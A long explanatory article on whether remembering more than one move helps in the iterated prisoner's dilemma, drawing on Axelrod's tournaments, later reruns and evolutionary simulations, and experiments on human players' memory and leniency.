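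Recognition does not guarantee cooperation. According to a Hebrew University press release on AlphaGalileo, *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, populations repeatedly became highly cooperative and withstood new defectors. But of the two populations the release shows over 2,000 generations, one became almost fully cooperative and the other collapsed into defection.

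Morozov told Nautilus that a group can grow quickly because others cooperate with it, but that the population then collapses if the group's members do not cooperate with each other. Even cooperative groups eventually give way to new mutants, so long stable periods alternate with rapid takeovers. Deception is another risk, because in the example above a defector that passed as a member of the group would earn 20x, twice as much as the real members. Morozov leaves the question of how players might hide or disguise their identity to future research.

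## Do tournaments among many strategies reward long memory?

The idea that one remembered move is enough comes in large part from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In a tournament, every strategy plays every other, and the one with the highest average score wins. The set of strategies stays the same throughout, so a strategy can win without being able to spread or last in an evolving population.

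### Axelrod's two tournaments

Academics from five disciplines submitted 14 programs to Axelrod's first tournament (*The Evolution of Cooperation*, 1984). Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. TFT, entered by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned. The top eight programs were all nice, at least until the last few rounds.

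Axelrod published his analysis and invited new entries. He received 62 programs from six countries, and TFT won again. He attributed its success to being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. A player needs to remember only one move to be all of these. Longer programs did no better on average than short ones.

But some programs with longer memories would have beaten TFT in the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was tit-for-two-tats, which Axelrod had sent to contestants as a sample. Another was a small variation on DOWNING, an entry that used the whole game so far to estimate how often its opponent cooperated after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, and then chose whatever would score highest in the long run. DOWNING initially assumed that opponents would not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds, provoked retaliation and came tenth. With a more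 optimistic initial assumption, it would have won by a large margin.

These results depended heavily on who entered. John Maynard Smith submitted tit-for-two-tats to the second tournament, where it came only 24th. One of its new opponents was TESTER, which defects in the first round to see whether the other player retaliates. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't, so TESTER soon starts defecting every second round. From then on, TESTER averages 4 points a round and tit-for-two-tats 1.5. TFT retaliates immediately, and TESTER then goes back to cooperating.

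The tournament format also affected which program won. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) used the scores from the first tournament to simulate a contest with three groups of five and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, TFT won 11% of the time, while two other nice programs won 55% between them. In their games against TFT, both programs scored 600 to TFT's 595, which is the result when a player cooperates with TFT for 198 rounds and then defects twice. That margin is enough to win a final against programs that always cooperate with each other. Their advantage in the final therefore seems to come from knowing when the game would end rather than from longer memory.

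### Running the original programs again

The code for the first tournament is lost. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* re-creates it from published descriptions, and the outcome changes with the random seed. The programs from the second tournament survive, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran that tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. TFT won 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, which originally came third, won 31%, so it could have won in 1980 with different luck.

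Borufsen's program usually plays like TFT but uses more of the game's history. It can break out of runs of mutual or alternating defection, and every 25 rounds it checks how often its opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems random or hostile, it switches to defection. It averaged 2.861 points a round and TFT averaged 2.878, so its extra memory made little difference against these opponents.

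TFT still usually wins when a few new strategies enter. Knight and colleagues tried every way of adding up to four entrants from a library of 209 other strategies. TFT won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These figures use scores averaged over many repetitions, so we can't directly compare them with the 63%. The original programs still made up almost the entire field, and many of their authors had designed them to do well with TFT.

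Larger changes did displace TFT. With a 1% error rate, it fell behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. When all 209 newer strategies took part without errors, Borufsen's program was again the best of the originals, in 16th place. Researchers had used computer searches to train 11 of the top 15 strategies. The winner was a lookup table that uses the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves.

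A trained memory-1 strategy came 11th in this field of 272, scoring 2.756 points a round compared with the winner's 2.802. Much of the advantage over the older programs may therefore come from training rather than longer memory. In a smaller field that combined the original programs with those from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, two generous memory-1 strategies came first and third. Borufsen's program came second and TFT fourth.

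### What winning strategies have in common

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments so that their results would depend less on any one set of strategies. They drew each set at random from 195 strategies and used it in four tournaments: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with errors, one with a random ending, and one with both errors and a random ending. Their main analysis covers only error rates and ending probabilities of up to 10%.

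No strategy was best in all four types of tournament. In fixed-length tournaments without errors, ten of the 15 best strategies were trained, including a memory-1 strategy in tenth place. The trained strategies had an advantage because researchers had trained them against many of the same opponents. DBS, which its designers built to handle errors, had the best median rank in fixed-length tournaments with errors but was 13th in those without.

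The next table gives correlations between a strategy's traits and its finishing position in fixed-length tournaments. A negative number means strategies with more of the trait tended to finish nearer the top.

| Trait | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| Cooperates after being exploited | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Cooperates after mutual defection | 0.41 | 0.55 |
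| Uses a larger share of the match's history | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Glynatsi and colleagues also estimated the effect of memory with the other traits held constant, and found that it helped only slightly. In tournaments without errors, using the whole history instead of none of it improved a strategy's position by about 1% of the field, or two places among 195. Always cooperating after being exploited, instead of never doing so, worsened its position by about 30% of the field.

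This estimate could understate the value of memory, since a player may need a long memory to decide when to retaliate or forgive. The simple correlations in the table avoid this problem, but they are also small. Both the estimate and the correlations are based on how much history a strategy uses rather than how well it uses it, so a poorly designed strategy with a long memory lowers the apparent benefit of memory.

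The winners' other traits help explain why remembering one round can be enough. Winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. TFT does this fairly well by copying its opponents. Winners also rarely defected first in long games without errors, retaliated more in short games and forgave more when there were errors. A memory-1 strategy can do all of this. Longer memory helps when opponents have patterns that a player can exploit. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore reject Axelrod's advice not to be too clever, and suggest that the best strategies exploit weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones.

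### Why a high score may not mean evolutionary success

A tournament gives equal weight to every opponent, including those that selection would soon eliminate. Axelrod simulated selection by letting the programs from his second tournament reproduce in proportion to their scores. HARRINGTON had come eighth and was the only program in the top 15 that was not nice. It spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs, but declined as they disappeared and was extinct by generation 1,000. TFT kept its lead throughout, although the simulation did not allow new mutants.

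Tournaments also give little weight to how well a strategy does against itself, which matters most once the strategy is common in a population. Axelrod paired each program with itself once, and Glynatsi and colleagues left these games out.

In their 2018 study of self-recognition, Knight and colleagues measured evolutionary success directly by simulating a Moran process for every pair among 164 strategies. Populations had 2 to 14 players, and each starting mixture was run 1,000 times. Games had Axelrod's payoffs and lasted 200 rounds, without errors, and no further mutants appeared. Of the 164 strategies, 29 remembered one round and 88 could use the entire history of the game.

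A single neutral mutant has a 7.1% chance of taking over a population of 14. The best invader, a trained machine with 16 states, averaged 21.0% across all opponents. Most of the other leading invaders also had long memories, but a trained memory-1 strategy came tenth with 19.2%. This strategy always cooperated after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting its opponent, about half the time after being exploited, and 12% of the time after mutual defection.

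Even the best invaders were little more likely than a neutral mutant to take over from a typical opponent. Their median chance was only 7.9%, probably because two nice strategies cooperate throughout and earn the same payoff. Their high averages came from replacing weaker strategies.

The best resister was Collective Strategy, which withstood a single mutant 99.8% of the time. The best memory-1 resister, Grim, did so 95.9% of the time, compared with the 92.9% expected if neither type had an advantage. In populations of more than three, no memory-1 strategy was among the top five. This is limited evidence for long memory, because most of the strategies remembered more than one round. Even if memory made no difference, the top five would contain no memory-1 strategy about 37% of the time.

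Success in the smallest population was a poor predictor of success in larger ones. ALLD was the second-best invader in a population of two but ranked 101st in a population of 14.

### How a handshake keeps mutants out

Collective Strategy resists mutants with a handshake, an opening sequence that lets players recognize others using the same strategy. It cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If its opponent does the same, it cooperates until the opponent defects again. If the opponent opens differently, it defects for the rest of the game.

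Its designers built this handshake in, but similar ones also evolved in training. Knight and colleagues trained three finite-state machines to take over populations in which they started as half the players. Two developed handshakes, one opening with two cooperations and a defection, and the other with a cooperation and two defections. The third, trained with a 1% error rate, did not develop one, and neither did the machines trained for high tournament scores.

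A handshake must include at least one defection, because otherwise any nice strategy would pass. Some opponents punish a first-round defection especially harshly, which may be why both trained machines start by cooperating.

The payoffs over 200 rounds show how a handshake protects a population.

| Pair | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| TFT and TFT | 600 | 600 |
| Collective Strategy and Collective Strategy | 598 | 598 |
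| Collective Strategy and TFT | 206 | 201 |

Two Collective Strategy players lose only 2 points each during the handshake, while a TFT mutant among them earns about a third of what they earn from each other. In a Moran process with a population of 14, the mutant has about a one in 200 chance of taking over. A nice mutant in a TFT population has a one in 14 chance, which is the chance expected without selection. The handshake therefore lets Collective Strategy stop nice strategies from drifting in, which TFT cannot do.

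The same handshake makes Collective Strategy poor at invading cooperative populations. A single mutant among TFT players earns 206 against each one, while they earn 600 from each other, so it also takes over only about once in 200 attempts. Among the 164 strategies, it ranked first at resisting invasion in populations of 14 but only 23rd at invading. The two trained machines with handshakes ranked second and third at resisting, and 46th and 30th, respectively, at invading.

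Training for tournament scores favours strategies that invade well, because a mutant starts out surrounded by other strategies and has to do well against them. Training machines that already make up half the population gives more weight to how they play against each other, so it favours resistance to invasion. Long memory can help with either, but a tournament mainly tests the ability to invade.

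Knight and colleagues expected errors to make handshakes less reliable but did not test this. With a 1% error rate, two Collective Strategy players would complete their opening correctly 96% of the time. But neither forgives a later defection, so their cooperation would then last only about 50 rounds on average.

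## How much do people remember when they play?

Researchers can read a computer program's code to find out how much of the past it uses, but they usually see only the moves a person makes, and many strategies can produce the same moves. Two people who cooperate in every round may be playing ALLC, TFT, tit-for-two-tats or Grim, since these strategies differ only in how they respond to defection.

Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, describe two ways around this problem. Researchers can ask players for a complete strategy and have a computer play it. The answers are clear, but people rarely stick to one rule when they choose their own moves, and if they must pick from a list, it may leave out the strategy they would have used. More often, researchers infer strategies from the moves people make, but they have to decide in advance which strategies to look for.

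### From moves to strategies

In a 2011 experiment, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette assumed that each player follows one strategy from a list and departs from it in any round with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 10%. Alice cooperates in round 1, Bob defects, and Alice defects in round 2. If Alice plays TFT, both moves follow her strategy, so their probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she plays tit-for-two-tats, her second move departs from her strategy, so the probability is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Grim also gives 0.81. If Bob cooperates in round 2, Alice's next move can distinguish TFT from Grim, because TFT then cooperates and Grim defects.

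Let Pᵢ(s) be the probability of all of player i's moves under strategy s. The method looks for the population shares p(s) that maximize

Σᵢ ln[Σₛ p(s)Pᵢ(s)].

The result depends on which strategies are on the list. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) reanalysed the 2011 data and estimated that 55% of players in one treatment used TFT. Yves Breitmoser (2015) attributed a single randomizing strategy, semi-grim, to 90% of players. Semi-grim responds the same way whichever player was exploited in the last round. Like TFT, it needs only one round of memory, but it also uses the player's own move.

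### Games with random errors

Fudenberg and colleagues added errors to their experiment, partly to see how players respond to defection. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play donation games with b/c set at 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. After every round, the game continued with probability 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Each person played about 11 games, each with a different partner, and the estimates use the last four.

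In a questionnaire, many players wrote that they had treated a first defection as an error and retaliated only after two or three. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "leniency", and they use "forgiveness" to mean returning to cooperation after punishing. TFT is forgiving but not lenient, while tit-for-two-tats is both. Lenient versions of Grim wait for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection, then defect forever. Every lenient strategy on their list except ALLC must remember more than one round.

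The next table adds up their estimates for these longer-memory lenient strategies and compares them with the main alternatives.

| b/c | Cooperation rate | Lenient and forgiving | Lenient but unforgiving | TFT | Grim | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 6% | 12% | 19% | 14% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 14% | 46% | 6% | 7% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 33% | 26% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 59% | 41% | 16% | 7% | 4% | 23% |

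Lenient strategies with longer memories accounted for 18% of players at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5 and nearly 60% at the higher ratios. Forgiveness became common only at 2.5 and above. The raw moves followed the same pattern. At ratios of 2 or more, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two thirds of the time. Once they had begun punishing, they returned to cooperating 18% of the time at a ratio of 2 and about a third of the time at 2.5 and 4.

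Leniency alone does not prove that players remember more than one round, because a GTFT player, who remembers only the last round, also lets some defections pass. The method would misclassify GTFT as tit-for-three-tats. When Fudenberg and colleagues added randomizing strategies to the list, they still attributed most of the leniency to longer memory, though they describe this analysis as a first step. They also found that players' odds of cooperating were about 2.7 times as high if their partner had cooperated two rounds earlier, holding the last round's moves constant.

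Another of their arguments is weaker. They take cooperation at ratios of 2 and 2.5 as a sign of longer memory, because neither TFT nor WSLS is an equilibrium there. But a GTFT player can make every opponent indifferent between cooperating and defecting by choosing g so that

δb(1 − g)(1 − 2ε) = c.

With δ = 7/8 and ε = 1/8, this gives g = 0.24 at a ratio of 2 and 0.39 at 2.5, so one round of memory is enough for a cooperative equilibrium at those ratios if players can randomize. At a ratio of 1.5, no value of g works.

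Longer memory also earned players little extra. At each ratio of 2 or more, the best strategy in use against the estimated mix of opponents was lenient, but it earned only 0.5% to 4% more than TFT. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016. Success there means a significant effect in the original direction, so the replication does not confirm the estimated shares of each strategy.

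### Games without errors

Fudenberg and colleagues also ran the game at b/c = 4 with fewer errors or none.

| Error rate | Cooperation rate | Lenient strategies with longer memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 83% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 57% |

In the treatment without errors, a partner's move two rounds earlier had no significant effect on a player's choice. When Fudenberg and colleagues combined this treatment with two earlier experiments, including the one by Dal Bó and Fréchette, strategies with at most one round of memory made up 76% of play, compared with 33% in games with errors.

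This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Games in the earlier experiments lasted only two or four rounds on average, so longer memory had little time to show. Even so, in one treatment with four-round games, an estimated 57% of players used tit-for-two-tats or two-tits-for-tat. A lack of errors can also hide longer memory. Fudenberg and colleagues classified 24% of players in their error-free treatment as ALLC, but some of them may have been lenient players who met few defections.

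Asking players for their strategies avoids part of this problem. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had players design strategies to play in their place, and found that this hardly changed the players' behavior. TFT and Grim were among the common choices, but WSLS was not. According to Rossetti and Hilbe, studies that allow for longer memory find either that it isn't needed to explain play or that players prefer a more lenient version of TFT.

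### A second task that uses memory

Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested memory more directly by making some students play the card game Memory, with 32 cards to match in pairs, between rounds. Students who weren't interrupted tended to use strategies like WSLS, which Milinski and Wedekind call Pavlovian. Students who played Memory tended to use strategies like GTFT, which don't require players to remember their own moves. Those who kept using Pavlovian strategies despite the interruption earned more in the dilemma but did worse at Memory. Some evolutionary models impose a similar penalty for remembering more.

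It is less certain that these players were using WSLS. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers classified 70% of players as Pavlovian and 30% as similar to GTFT (*Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wedekind and Milinski, 1996). Their evidence was that players rarely cooperated after exploiting a partner. Fudenberg and colleagues object that these players also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, which fits Grim better than WSLS. If the same is true of the 1998 players, the card game still changed their strategies, but the strategy they gave up may not have been WSLS.

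In *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner’s dilemma* (2015), Soutschek and Schubert found that players used strategies less well when a second task required them to keep updating information in memory, but not when it only required them to hold information there. A player who tracks recent moves has to do the same kind of updating every round.

A second task can also affect cooperation without interfering with memory of past moves. Mieth, Buchner and Bell's *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) found that people cooperated less while classifying tones. Their 2016 paper, *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*, had found no effect of mental load. A change in the cooperation rate alone is therefore poor evidence about memory, and changes in how players respond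 to past moves are more informative.

### Forgetting what partners did

Players in most experiments face one partner at a time. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, tested how well people keep track of several. They showed 216 people the moves of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners in mixed order and paid them for recalling each partner's last move. Participants were wrong 9.5% of the time with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Seeing one other partner before recalling a partner's move roughly doubled the error rate, but a longer history with the same partner made no difference.

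Stevens and colleagues then built this forgetting into a simulation with nine strategies, including TFT, GTFT and WSLS. ALLD took over in 83% of runs and Grim in the other 17%, and players cooperated in only 6% of interactions. Cooperation reached only 13% with the lower error rates from the five-partner group.

This collapse depends partly on the game. The simulation used Axelrod's payoffs and ten-round games. In a long donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, GTFT players who forgive one defection in three and misremember 9.5% of moves, but make no other errors, cooperate with each other 86% of the time. They earn 1.72 a round, while an ALLD mutant earns 1.19. At a 24% error rate, they still earn slightly more than the mutant, 1.51 to 1.48. Forgetting should harm all-or-none players more, because they need matching records of the past to resume cooperation.

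The recall task also differed from a real game in that the simulated partners moved at random. Real partners often behave consistently, and Stevens and colleagues suggest that people may remember what type of player each partner is instead of each move. A more recent experiment in *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function* (Abel, 2025) fits this idea. Participants first saw which players cooperated and which cheated, then chose how to treat each one. They cooperated more with previous cooperators than with cheaters or new players. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 20 cents and c = 10 cents. Discussing the players with others between the two phases did not improve these decisions.

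### Controlling how much players see

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, controlled memory by showing players part of the record. They had 368 students in Beijing play 150 rounds in groups of eight, switching anonymous partners every round. Before each move, the screen showed what the player and their current partner had done in their last zero, one, two, three or four meetings. The payoffs were equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 2.

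Cooperation fell to about 10% with no history but eventually rose above 50% with any history, peaking at about 60% with two rounds. This peak was significantly higher than the rates with zero and four rounds, but not those with one or three. The experiment provides strong evidence that some history helps, and much weaker evidence that two rounds are best. Ma and colleagues fitted a model that also peaks at two rounds, but it had two adjustable parameters and only four averages to match.

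Players mostly responded to how often a partner had cooperated, and 70–80% of them generally cooperated with partners who had done so at least half the time. This resembles a counting strategy. In simulations, longer counts added little cooperation, which is consistent with the small effect of letting players see extra rounds. A longer record also made both cooperation and defection more persistent. Players were less likely to break a run of mutual cooperation if they could see more of it, but those who saw only one round found it easier to start cooperating again after defecting.

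### Which predictions fit what people do

Models of repeated games are better at predicting when people cooperate than at predicting which strategies they use. Rossetti and Hilbe report that cooperation rises with the benefit and with the chance of another round, as expected. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, cooperation was much more common at the three ratios where a cooperative equilibrium exists.

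WSLS is a much worse prediction of how people play. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of it in the main treatments, even at b/c = 4, where it is an equilibrium. It would have earned players 15% less than tit-for-two-tats. A close relative of AON2 never had an estimated share above 3%. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people may find it hard to understand a partner who resumes cooperation only after both have defected.

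When there were errors, people did use a second round of memory, but mostly to wait before punishing, whereas AON2, an all-or-none strategy, uses it to punish for longer. Opponents can exploit this leniency. At ratios of 2.5 and 4, the most profitable strategy tested was to defect once and then play tit-for-two-tats, but its advantage was less than 1%, and almost nobody was estimated to use it.

The players had little chance to learn such small differences in a 90-minute session. Even much larger differences often had no effect. At b/c = 4, 23% of players used ALLD, although it earned 29% less than the best strategy in use. Meeting a partner who cooperated in the first round raised a player's chance of doing the same in the next game only from 65% to 72%. The strategies people use in a laboratory may therefore be largely habits they already had.

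In the evolutionary models, by contrast, small payoff differences can accumulate over thousands of generations. Selection might therefore preserve WSLS even though few students use it, and mutants that exploit tit-for-two-tats might eliminate it despite its popularity. Ma and colleagues suggest that human working memory may have stayed small because limited memory favours cooperation, but a difference between groups of students over 150 rounds is very weak evidence for this.
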